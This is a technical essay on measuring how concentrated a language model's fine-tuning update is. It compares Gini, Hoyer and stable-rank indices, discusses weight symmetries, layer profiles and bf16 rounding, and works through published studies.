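*Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists (Del Giudice, 2020), recommends order 1 for general use and order 2 for a more cautious estimate. It advises against infinite order, which ignores everything except the largest value. For example, four directions with energies 2, 2, 0 and 0 have the same stable rank (the infinite-order count) as four with energies 2, 1, 1 and 0, namely 2. The choice of order can also make a large difference with real data. In answers from 617,180 people, 30 personality traits amounted to 17.5 effective dimensions at order 1, 10.8 at order 2 and 4.4 at infinite order.

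That advice suits someone who wants to describe a whole dataset, but the stable rank's narrowness can be an advantage when the question is narrow too. The inverse of the stable rank is exactly the fraction of an update's energy lost by removing the strongest direction, and the top-k share is the same fraction for the k strongest directions. These are the right numbers to report for the claim that an editor can remove most of a change by altering a few directions, and a Gini index is at best an indirect substitute.

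Del Giudice also warns against treating an effective number as a literal description of the data. Update A has a participation ratio of 4.1, but it has one strong direction and nine weak ones, not four main directions.

### The six criteria

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) is usually cited to support preferring Gini. It compares fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which came from early work on the distribution of wealth. The criteria, stated in terms of units and energy, are as follows.

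- Robin Hood: moving energy from a larger unit to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers the index.
- Scaling: multiplying every unit's energy by the same number leaves the index unchanged.
- Rising Tide: adding the same energy to every unit lowers the index, unless the units were already equal.
- Cloning: joining the list to an exact copy of itself leaves the index unchanged.
- Bill Gates: once a unit is large enough, making it larger still raises the index.
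- Babies: adding units with no energy raises the index.

Only Gini met all six criteria. Hoyer came second, failing only Cloning. But Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that any measure satisfying Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also satisfies Babies. Because the criteria overlap, meeting all six is less impressive than meeting six independent criteria would be.

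Hoyer's failure comes from its scaling. Suppose we join a list to copies of itself until there are m in all. The sum Σcᵢ becomes m times as large and √Σcᵢ² becomes √m times as large, so their ratio grows by √m. The √N in the formula also grows by √m. The whole numerator is therefore √m times its old value, but the denominator, √N − 1, grows by slightly more than that because the 1 stays fixed. The result is the old value multiplied by

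(√N − 1) / (√N − 1/√m),

a factor that Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, also derive. Adding one copy of A lowers its Hoyer measure from 0.53 to 0.46. The reduction would be about 7% for a list of 24 layers and only half a percent for 4,096 directions.

That 1 makes Hoyer equal exactly 1 whenever a single unit holds everything. No index can do this for every N and also satisfy Robin Hood and Cloning. If a list with one holder has an index of 1, Cloning requires the index to stay at 1 when the list is joined to a copy of itself. But the joined list has two equal holders, and Robin Hood requires the index to rise above 1 if all the energy moves to one of them. Gini avoids this conflict because its maximum is 1 − 1/N. Some versions of Gini multiply by N/(N − 1) to reach 1, and these fail Cloning for the same reason. Pastor and colleagues use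 a version with a different size correction and find that it fails Cloning too. For A, the three versions give 0.36, 0.40 and 0.33 respectively.

HHI meets more of the criteria than one might expect. Its square root is among the fifteen measures if the amounts are energies, and Hurley and Rickard list it as failing Rising Tide, Cloning and Babies. The Rising Tide entry appears to be a mistake. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each of the amounts 1, 3 and 5 lowers HHI from 0.432 to 0.406, as the criterion requires. HHI does fail the other two, because joining a list to its copy halves it (Cloning) and adding empty units doesn't change it (Babies).

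Multiplying HHI by N fixes both failures. Duplicating the list doubles N and halves HHI, so the product stays the same, while adding an empty unit raises N and therefore the product. The product satisfies all six criteria, and its inverse is the effective number divided by N, which is how Altaf reports the participation ratio. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) cites a proof by Diao and colleagues that the PQ index, which compares two ways of averaging the same list, also meets all six. The criteria therefore give little reason to choose Gini over a participation ratio expressed as a fraction of N.

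It is debatable whether an index of fine-tuning should satisfy Cloning. Suppose one update has 100 equally strong directions out of 1,000, and another has 400 out of 4,000. An index that satisfies Cloning gives both the same score, because each uses a tenth of the available directions. A plain participation ratio gives 100 and 400. Pastor and colleagues describe this as the difference between a relative and an absolute measure. The fraction may be better for comparing models of different sizes, but the count is needed to know how many directions an editor would have to change. Hurley and Rickard accept that the criterion is arguable for some uses. With a fixed number of units, it also does not separate Gini from Hoyer.

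The six properties leave out a useful one, which is whether an index can be split into concentration between groups and concentration within them. This matters because units often come in groups, as directions do within layers. Entropy splits exactly into the entropy between groups plus the average entropy within them, weighted by each group's share. Suppose two layers hold 80% and 20% of an update's energy, and each spreads its part evenly over four directions. The update then has 1.65 effective layers with four directions each, or 6.6 effective directions. Gini has no such formula in general, as Komarova explains, so a single Gini index over every direction in a model can't be split into a part due to layers and a part due to directions without a remainder.

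Hurley and Rickard wrote their sparsity criteria for people who separate mixed sounds or compress signals, but the criteria apply equally to incomes, pixels and weights. None of them concerns training or behaviour. An index that satisfies them is a sound measure of unevenness, but an uneven update isn't necessarily shallow or easily undone.

### What shares leave out: sign, size and position

The shares are computed from squared values, so the updates ΔW and −ΔW have identical shares and the same value on every index above. But if ΔW is small enough and adding it to the base model's weights makes the model refuse more, subtracting it will usually make the model refuse less.

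Altaf found something close to this in practice. One model was trained with DPO on real preference pairs, and another on the same pairs with a random half reversed, which left no overall preference to learn. As fractions of the largest possible rank, the stable ranks of the two updates were 0.053 and 0.055. Cosine similarity, which keeps the sign, was 0.084 between two runs on real preferences and 0.040 between a real run and the half-reversed one. The preferences affected the update's direction but had almost no effect on its stable rank. This is one comparison on one small model, and the two real runs shared some training pairs, but the result is what we would expect from the algebra.

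These indices also don't measure the size of the update, because they depend only on shares. An easy fix is to report, alongside the index, the update's energy relative to that of the base model's weights.

These indices ignore position, which is the most serious loss for a question about depth. Hurley and Rickard make it a basic condition that reordering a list must not change the index. That makes sense for incomes, where it shouldn't matter who is rich, but in a model it may matter a great deal which unit holds the largest share. The index would be the same whether the 46% fell in a layer that refusal depends on or in one that mostly affects formatting.

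*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, shows the problem with token positions as the units. A small base model from the Qwen3 family wrote solutions to problems from six benchmarks, and the researchers measured how far its predictions at each token differed from those of a much larger reasoning model. The Gini index of these differences over token positions averaged 0.936. If the differences were equal at some tokens and zero at the rest, that figure would mean that the predictions differed at 6.4% of the tokens.

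The 0.936 comes from comparing models of very different sizes, so it does not measure what fine-tuning changed. Shen and colleagues also scored disagreement by cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the base model's predictions. A token can therefore score highly because that entropy is high, even where the two models' predictions are identical, so some of the concentration may come from the base model alone.

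The index also did not show where the disagreement was, so Shen and colleagues had to plot the positions of the top 1% of tokens separately. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through a response, and past 20% they were barely more common than if they had been spread evenly. Their intervention suggests that the exact positions matter. When the larger model chose about 4% of the tokens, at the points of greatest disagreement, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 36.0% to 61.4%. When it chose the opening tokens instead, up to a quarter of the response, the share rose only to 58.4%.

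For safety training, the position of the change is almost all that matters, but the Gini index and effective number ignore it. For example, two aligned models that write 100-token responses could each differ from their base model at only five tokens, by the same amount at each. If one differs at the first five and the other at the last five, both have a Gini index of 0.95 and an effective number of 5. The first has the pattern that Qi and colleagues associated with fragile refusals, while the second would begin every answer to a harmful request just as its base model does. The average position, weighted by each token's share of the change, distinguishes them: it is token 3 for the first model and token 98 for the second.

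## Choose the unit: weights, layers, attention heads or directions

The choice of unit can matter more than the choice of index. Suppose a model has 24 layers with seven weight matrices each, and fine-tuning changes only one matrix per layer, by the same amount in every layer. If the units are layers, the Gini index is 0 because every layer changes equally. If the units are matrices, the index is 1 − 24/168, or 0.86, because 24 of the 168 matrices contain the whole update.

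A second difficulty is that two different sets of weights can give the same output for every input. A change from one such set to another is called a symmetry. If an index changes under a symmetry, its value depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have.

### Single weights depend on the choice of axes

A 2×2 update with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) has all its energy in one of its four entries, so its entry-level Gini index is 0.75, the highest possible value for four units. After a 45-degree rotation of the input and output axes, the same update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). All four entries are now equal, so the Gini index is 0. In both cases, the energy is 4, the only nonzero singular value is 2, and the stable rank is 1.

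Rotating the input and output axes replaces ΔW with QΔWRᵀ, where Q and R are rotation matrices. This changes the entries of ΔW but not its singular values, and that is the main argument for counting directions instead of weights.

The argument matters in practice because one can rotate the axes of a real transformer's residual stream without changing the model's output. Many models apply RMSNorm before each attention or MLP module. RMSNorm divides a token's list of numbers by its overall size, then multiplies each number by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the list's size, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. This isn't generally true of the gains, but one can first absorb them into the next weight matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) describes. One then applies the rotation to every matrix that writes to the residual stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix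 that reads from it. The embeddings, all the layers and the output head must use the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) notes. Models with the older LayerNorm need more work, because LayerNorm also subtracts the list's average, which a rotation does not preserve. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to rewrite such a model in RMSNorm form first.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated copy of a model gives the same outputs as the original, so the rotation can go undetected. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would show a very large "update" even though the two behave identically. The subtraction only makes sense when both models share the same axes. This is rarely a problem in practice, because an aligned model normally inherits its base model's axes.

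Inside the modules, the freedom varies.

- Value and output matrices. An attention head averages value vectors from earlier tokens and multiplies the average by an output matrix, with nothing nonlinear in between. Any invertible change of basis in the value vectors therefore cancels if the output matrix reverses it. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that individual value directions are not uniquely identifiable.
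- Query and key matrices. These determine how much attention one token pays to another. Many models encode token positions by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), and a change of basis has to respect those pairs. Models also often make several heads share one set of keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts what is left. With 32 query heads, eight key groups and 128 numbers per head, the free parameters per layer fall from 524,288 to 1,024.
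- MLP hidden units. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so mixing the units would change the result. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, work through why the weights cannot absorb such a rotation. One can reorder or rescale hidden units but not blend them, which makes a hidden unit a much better-defined thing to count than a single weight.

Every attention and MLP matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, so the entries of all of them depend on its axes. There is some evidence that training makes these axes meaningful. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models, although theory suggested they should not. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the most common optimizer, which scales the step for each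 weight by that weight's own recent gradients.

Later work supports the idea that Adam depends on the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared training in original and rotated axes on a matrix-fitting problem. Plain gradient descent reached the same matrix in both, to about fifteen decimal places. With Adam, the two resulting matrices differed by about a third of the matrix's size, although neither set of axes gave systematically better results.

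A concentration index computed over individual weights depends on the optimizer as well as the safety data. On its first step, Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own absolute value, apart from a tiny stabilising constant, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If one gradient is a thousand times larger than the rest, gradient descent produces a highly concentrated update, while Adam produces one with a Gini index of 0. The effect is less extreme in later steps, but it remains.

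Counting weights still works for some practical questions, such as how many numbers someone must store to turn the base model into the aligned one. But the count does not reliably indicate the number of directions, as the earlier diagonal example showed.

### Rescaling moves energy between matrices

Using directions as the unit solves the rotation problem, but a second symmetry, rescaling, affects comparisons between matrices. When a model applies W₁ and then W₂ with nothing nonlinear between them, multiplying W₁ by 3 and dividing W₂ by 3 leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Rescaling both the base and the aligned model this way therefore preserves their behavior, but it changes the updates from ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ to 3ΔW₁ and ΔW₂/3. If the two updates had equal energy before, their energy ratio becomes 9 to 1/9, or 81 to 1. The first matrix's share of the energy rises from 50% to 98.8%, and the Herfindahl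 index over the two matrices rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

Several pairs of weights in a transformer can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the model's output. In an attention head, one can scale the value weights up and the output weights down by the same factor, or do the same with the query and key weights. In the SwiGLU MLP of Llama-style models, an up projection feeds each hidden unit, a separate gate multiplies the result, and a down projection writes it back to the residual stream. The gate weights must stay fixed because the gate includes the nonlinear function, but each hidden unit's up and down weights can be rescaled in the same way. So can a normalisation gain and the matrices that read from it.

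The rescaling can change layer totals, even though these pairs mostly sit inside one layer. For example, two updates with energy 1 each have a total of 2 before the rescaling and 9.1 after it.

Normalisation gains can also change the count of directions. Suppose the update to a 2×2 matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the gains in front of it are 3 and 1 in both models. The update has two equal directions and a stable rank of 2. Multiplying the gains into the matrix gives singular values of 3 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.1. The second figure is better to report because the matrix that includes the gains acts directly on the normalised activations.

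In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested how rescaling affects rankings of attention heads. Kim ranked heads by the size of their gradients rather than their updates, but the same kind of algebra applies. In 66 tests on attention layers of text classifiers, Kim gave the heads different scales, checked that every predicted label stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. In the median test, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier, once under each ranking. The two sets of removed heads differed in only four heads, but one pruned model scored 50.92%, about chance, and the other scored 94.84%.

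Kim also proves that choosing suitable scales can put the heads in any order. For updates, if a head's value and output updates have energies a and b, rescaling by c makes their total ac² + b/c². This total has a minimum but no maximum, so a suitable c can raise each head's total above the previous head's.

Kim imposed those scales deliberately, but balancing the paired matrices in eight public checkpoints required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. The ratio of two energies changes with the fourth power of the scale, so these imbalances would change it by a factor of about two at most, far less than 81. That is reassuring for a rough comparison, though the checkpoints were text and image classifiers, not chat models. Some compression tools also deliberately rescale weights before release, so a downloaded model may have a larger imbalance than training produced.

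The simplest remedy is to divide the size of each update by the size of the base weights, since the scale appears in both and cancels. If heads or hidden units have their own scales, one must compute the ratio separately for each. Another remedy is to rescale the two matrices in each pair to equal size before measuring. Kim found that this balancing restored the same top three heads in all 66 tests.

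A more thorough remedy is to measure the change in the product of a head's value and output weights. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) uses this product because no internal change of basis affects it, so measuring it also removes the rotation problem inside the head. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training two thin matrices, B and A, and using their product as the update. Indices should likewise describe BA, because B and A separately depend on an arbitrary basis.

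None of these remedies makes a ranking useful. Kim points out that removing the heads selected after balancing can still harm accuracy. Testing whether safety depends on the heads that changed most requires ablation.

### Layers: change rises towards the output

Fine-tuning of almost any kind changes some layers more than others. This is a problem with using layers as the unit, although people who call safety training shallow are often thinking of layers.

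*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed activations at different depths, using 240 runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Billa ran 290 fixed inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. The main measure, Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, so a mere change of axes doesn't count. A straight line fitted to the seven distances sloped upwards in 189 of 190 standard runs, meaning that activations changed more towards the output.

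Larger changes in later layers could have two ordinary explanations. Later activations contain the accumulated effects of changes in earlier layers, and later layers are closer to the training objective and tend to receive larger gradients. Billa tested the gradient explanation with a control called equal-step, which rescales each layer's update after every optimizer step to exactly a thousandth of the size of the layer's weights. This keeps the update's direction but makes every layer move by the same proportion at each step.

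Five models, each trained on four objectives, gave 20 comparisons. The slope remained positive in 10 of the 12 comparisons for models where attention feeds into the MLP within a layer, but in only three of the eight for models where the two work in parallel, and one of those three was barely above zero. The results for ordinary next-word prediction, the objective most like supervised fine-tuning, are below.

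| Model | Layer design | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | attention, then MLP | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | attention, then MLP | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

Larger gradients therefore explain all of the slope in one of these models, part of it in another and none of it in two. The result also differs between sizes of the same model. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had an equal-step slope of 0.265, while a smaller Pythia model had a slope of zero. The equal-step control also magnifies noise in early layers that receive almost no gradient, which Billa suggests is why the slope collapsed under some other objectives. A flat profile under equal-step is therefore weaker evidence that larger gradients caused the slope than it first appears.

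Differences between architectures are the more serious obstacle to reading depth from an index. Billa uses a second measure of activation change and reports what fraction of the total fell at each of the seven depths. The Gini index over depths, calculated from the average profiles, is 0.50 for BERT-base and 0.85 for GPT-2, out of a maximum of 0.86. GPT-2's figure would look like strong evidence of shallow training to someone who didn't know that the architecture usually produces it. Billa did not study instruction tuning, preference training or safety data, so the normal profile for safety fine-tuning could differ, but a layer index clearly needs a comparison within the same architecture.

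A large weight change in a layer also doesn't make it the best layer to train. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that weight changes in OLMo2-13B, an open model, grew from about 0.05 in early layers to over 0.10 in the last. They then used LoRA to train only some of the layers, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly the same each time. On school mathematics, training a wide middle section of the model gave 30% accuracy, against 27% for training every layer. On a test involving toxic text, accuracy was 45.0% after training the first tenth of the model, 47.7% after training the fifth tenth and 38.2% after training the last tenth, where ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights most.

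Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, but the gains and losses they cite were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too small to support a conclusion. The training results are stronger, but they concern where training works best when it is restricted to part of the model, and the behaviour may lie elsewhere after ordinary training.

In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on reasoning tasks and measured how much each matrix changed relative to its original size. One model's score on a set of programming problems fell from 8.8% to 6.3% after they trained all its layers. They then used the measurements to restrict training to the first two and last two layers, and the score reached 10.1%. But they did not report trying four other layers, so the improvement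 may come from training less of the model.

### Units of unequal size

Raw energy is biased towards large units because they contain more weights. If every weight in two matrices changes by the same amount, a matrix with 900 weights gets 90% of the total energy and one with 100 weights gets 10%. A concentration index over the two matrices would show concentration even though they differ only in size. Dividing each unit's energy by its number of weights removes this effect.

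Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, ran this check on an update that really was concentrated. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, to plan sequences of five learning activities. The training examples maximised a score that judged each activity separately, so the highest-scoring plan repeated the same choices five times. The tuned model did this in every case they tested. In blind ratings by trained educators, the plans' score fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

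The output projection, the final matrix that converts activations into scores for each token, held between 75% and 93% of the update's energy, depending on the size of the LoRA matrices. The output projection's own size did not explain this share, because its update was 18 to 30 times larger per element than that of any layer.

Energy was spread fairly evenly across the four quarters of the 64-layer stack, each of which held between 23% and 31% of the layers' total. But at one LoRA setting, the output projection had 89% of the energy in the whole update. If we assume the layers have equal energy, the Gini index at that setting is about 0.87 over all 65 units, while over the four quarters of the stack it is at most 0.06. Whether this update looks evenly spread or extremely concentrated therefore depends on whether the output projection is counted.

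This case gives some support to the idea that superficial training produces a concentrated update. The tuned model's behaviour was superficial, since 748 of the 750 descriptions in one set of plans were copied word for word from the training material. Four versions trained on more varied examples had between 41% and 80% of their energy in the output projection. But the ranges overlap, and the researchers trained each version only once, without fixing the random seed. They also did not remove the output projection's update to see whether the repetition stopped. The task was lesson planning, so we can't assume that refusal training produces the same pattern.

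A concentration index also depends on which units training could change. Ghosh and colleagues report that attention and MLP matrices changed far more than normalisation layers, but the settings they list apply LoRA only to attention and MLP matrices, so the contrast follows from the set-up. Counting the untrained parts as units would raise the Gini index without revealing anything about the training data. An index should cover only trainable units, or the report should at least state how many units were frozen.

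### Match the unit to the question

The best unit depends on the question, and none is an obvious match for the developer with two models. A sensible start is to absorb the normalisation gains into the weights, then count directions within each matrix and record each matrix's change relative to its original size. The direction counts show whether the changes are narrow, and the relative sizes show where they are.

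| Unit | Question it answers | Symmetry that breaks it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | How many stored numbers differ? | Rotating the residual stream or a head's value vectors | Count directions, or state that the result holds only for the model's own axes |
| MLP hidden unit | Which hidden units did training change? | Trading scale between up and down weights | Balance each pair, or use relative change per hidden unit |
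| Direction within a matrix | How much of the update would disappear if someone removed its strongest directions? | Moving scale between normalisation gains and weights; changing a head's internal basis by more than a rotation | Absorb the gains first; use products for attention heads |
| Attention head | Which heads did training change? | Changing the basis or scale of value and output weights, or of query and key weights | Measure the change in the product of each pair |
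| Whole matrix or module | Which kind of component changed most? | Trading scale between paired matrices | Use relative change after balancing, and check the change per element |
| Layer | Where in the stack did the weights change? | Trading scale within a layer, which alters its total | Balance pairs before adding them up, and compare only within one architecture |

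## Check the weight difference for rounding and wrong checkpoints

Every index over an update is computed from the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. Rounding may have erased small changes before the subtraction, and the aligned model may have been fine-tuned from a different base checkpoint. Neither problem produces an error message, and the subtraction still gives a matrix of plausible numbers from which a Gini index and a stable rank can be computed.

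### The finding that most weights stay the same

A dispute about reinforcement learning shows how much rounding can matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten released models with their versions from just before reinforcement learning or preference training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this test, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

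None of these comparisons isolates safety training, but developers use the same methods to teach refusal. A Gini index over individual weights would be very high for most of these updates, so someone who equates changing few weights with shallow training would conclude that reinforcement learning is shallow.

The changes look spread out, however, across layers and directions. Nearly every matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, apart from the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. In the four models with reported ranks, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the highest possible rank. An update can change few weights and still have high rank, since even a diagonal matrix, which is mostly zeros, can have full rank.

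Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They trained a model normally, recorded which weights had changed, then returned to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. The retrained models scored higher than the normally trained ones, so training evidently did not need to update the frozen weights. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9% on five tests, against 40.3% for the normally trained one. With a reinforcement learning method, the retrained model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8%.

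They also found that the two DPO models matched in 94.0% of their weights, and the two reinforcement learning models in 90.5%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two models could match in most weights simply because training left those weights unchanged. In the released Tulu model with eight billion weights, 81.4% of the weights were the same as before DPO. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the match rose to 100%, but the peak learning rate, which scales each training step, was only 0.0000005. A typical step moves a weight by about that much, so a weight would need some 200 steps in the same direction to exceed the tolerance.

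The researchers attributed small weight changes to training on text the model would probably have written anyway. One model trained on a selection of its own answers kept 91.2% of its weights unchanged, even though the method was supervised fine-tuning, while two models that went through DPO on unfamiliar data kept less than 8%. But some of these comparisons used released models, whose learning rates and other settings could also have differed.

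### How rounding hides small changes

All the models in that study were in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits. Between one power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 (1/8192) apart. An update has to exceed half that gap, about 0.00006, to change the stored weight. A typical single step in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, about 20 times too small.

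Training still works because the optimizer usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, called the master weights, in 32-bit format (fp32). Small steps accumulate there, and the software rounds the master weights to bf16 each time it runs the model. If a master weight near 0.02 starts exactly at a bf16 value, it needs 21 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction before it rounds to the next one. If the steps keep changing direction, the bf16 value may never change, even though the master weight changes at every step.

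Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that this happens in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train five models on mathematics and compared the bf16 weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights stayed the same, although about 99% had received a nonzero gradient. This is because, at their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is usually too small to change any weight much larger than 0.0008, and about 95% to 98% of the weights were above that size.

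*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same training run in four number formats. The table shows how many weights changed from one model update to the next.

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| fp32 master weights | 99.46% |
| fp16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

The training was identical in all four rows, so the difference between 99.46% and 0.61% comes entirely from the conversion to bf16.

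These figures describe single updates. More weights change over a whole run as small steps accumulate, which is probably why the share of unchanged weights is around 99% for one step but often much lower for a finished model. Training length isn't the only factor, though, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

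### A better test, and what it leaves unexplained

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 because the gap between bf16 values shrinks as weights get smaller, and below about 0.002 it is less than the tolerance. A weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, passing more than a hundred bf16 values, and still count as unchanged. Using a smaller tolerance sometimes changed the original figures substantially. In one of the preference-trained models, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% at a tolerance of 0.00001 to 71.8% at 0.00000001. For DeepSeek's mathematics model, it fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

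Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged if the difference was at most 0.1% of the larger value. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than that, so the test effectively checks whether the stored values are identical. Under this better test, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, with 36% to 92% unchanged compared with 0.6% to 18.8% on a newer set of models.

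This sparsity does not show that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more steps would be large enough to change the stored weights, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared when weights were stored in fp32. Learning rate may also explain much of the difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, and supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher ones. A fair comparison would use the same learning rate for both and measure the fp32 weights.

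Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because master weights let small steps accumulate. They argue that the pretrained model biases reinforcement learning towards changing particular weights, and that rounding makes this bias look like sparsity. Five training runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, did tend to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, against 43% expected by chance.

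Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. Runs from the same model begin with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change in bf16, and Zhu and colleagues found that the updates fell on small weights more often than expected by chance.

In a further test, they rotated or reordered parts of two attention layers without changing the model's output, then trained the model again. The overlap with the original run's changes fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as strong causal evidence that the bias comes from the pretrained model's structure. But after a rotation, a given position in the matrix no longer holds the same weight, so the overlap could fall even if training made the same change, expressed in the rotated axes. The rotation also changes which weights are small. The experiment rules out a preference for fixed positions in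 the matrix, but it can't show whether the bias comes from the pretrained model's structure or from rounding.

In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) give better evidence that learning really is concentrated. They measured each weight's Fisher information, which is high if a small change in the weight strongly affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. They prove that a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher information times a factor that depends on the training signal. A weight with little influence on the answers therefore gets a small expected gradient, whatever the reward. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, they selected the 0.1% with the highest Fisher information before training. Training only those weights on mathematics gave 85% of the improvement from training all the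 weights, and random selections of the same size did much worse.

Rounding after the fact can't explain that result, because the researchers chose the weights in advance. But the result shows only that a few weights are enough, and ordinary training may still use many others. The bound also applies to gradients, and Adam can still take a full-sized step on a weight with a small gradient.

The choice of optimizer can greatly affect how concentrated an update looks. In *Do We Need Adam?*, a follow-up to the original study, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics, once with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and once with plain gradient descent. The average scores were nearly the same, at 55.6% and 55.8%. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged, while gradient descent left 99.99% unchanged. The update's effective rank was 88% of the maximum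 with AdamW and 26% with gradient descent. The gradient descent update would therefore score as far more concentrated on an index, although the two models had learned about equally well.

### What the extra zeros do to an index

Suppose rounding turns a fraction z of an update's entries into zeros, regardless of their size. On a Lorenz diagram, the curve is now flat for the first z of the entries, and the original curve is squeezed into the remaining 1 − z. The area under the curve shrinks by the factor 1 − z. Since the Gini index is one minus twice that area, it rises from G to

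G′ = 1 − (1 − z)(1 − G) = z + (1 − z)G.

Rounding can make the weight changes from the same training look more concentrated. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the Gini index of their absolute sizes is about 0.41. With z = 0.7, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues measured, it becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.41, or 0.82. The Gini index of the energies would rise from 0.64 to 0.89. The Herfindahl index also rises because each surviving share is larger. The effective number of weights falls to about 30% of its original value.

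In practice, the effect of rounding on a change depends on the change's size. Suppose three weights start at bf16 values near 0.02, where adjacent values are about 0.00012 apart, and change by 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.00010. The first two changes are less than half the gap, so they round to zero. The third rounds up to the full gap. The Gini index of the absolute changes rises from 0.31 to 0.67, partly because of the zeros and partly because rounding enlarged the remaining change. So we can't recover the true index by solving the formula for G. The formula shows how large the effect can be, but correcting the index requires more precise weights.

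Rounding often has the opposite effect on how concentrated an update looks across directions. It adds many weak directions, which raise the threshold count and make the update look more diffuse, but hardly affect the stable rank. An update can therefore look very concentrated by its weights and very spread out by a count of its directions, largely because of rounding.

### Checking for rounding

The first check is what precision the weights were stored in, both in the released files and during training. If the developer has kept fp32 weights from before and after the fine-tuning, those are the ones to subtract. But an fp32 file may have been converted from bf16, which doesn't restore the lost digits and leaves the last 16 bits of every number as zeros.

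Some training software keeps no master weights, so the steps that rounding removes never accumulate. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found that in models that control robots, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights every time Singh checked. For one model at its default learning rate, adding an fp32 master copy raised the success rate on a set of tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%. Without a master copy, the weight difference still correctly shows how the weights changed, but the model has lost much of its training.

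This is easy to miss. Singh read one program's code and judged it safe, but then ran it and found that nearly all the trainable weights were in bf16. The training loss still fell, so it didn't clearly reveal the problem either. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bf16 needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps, so developers may compensate without meaning to. Two models that differ in precision may therefore also differ in learning rate.

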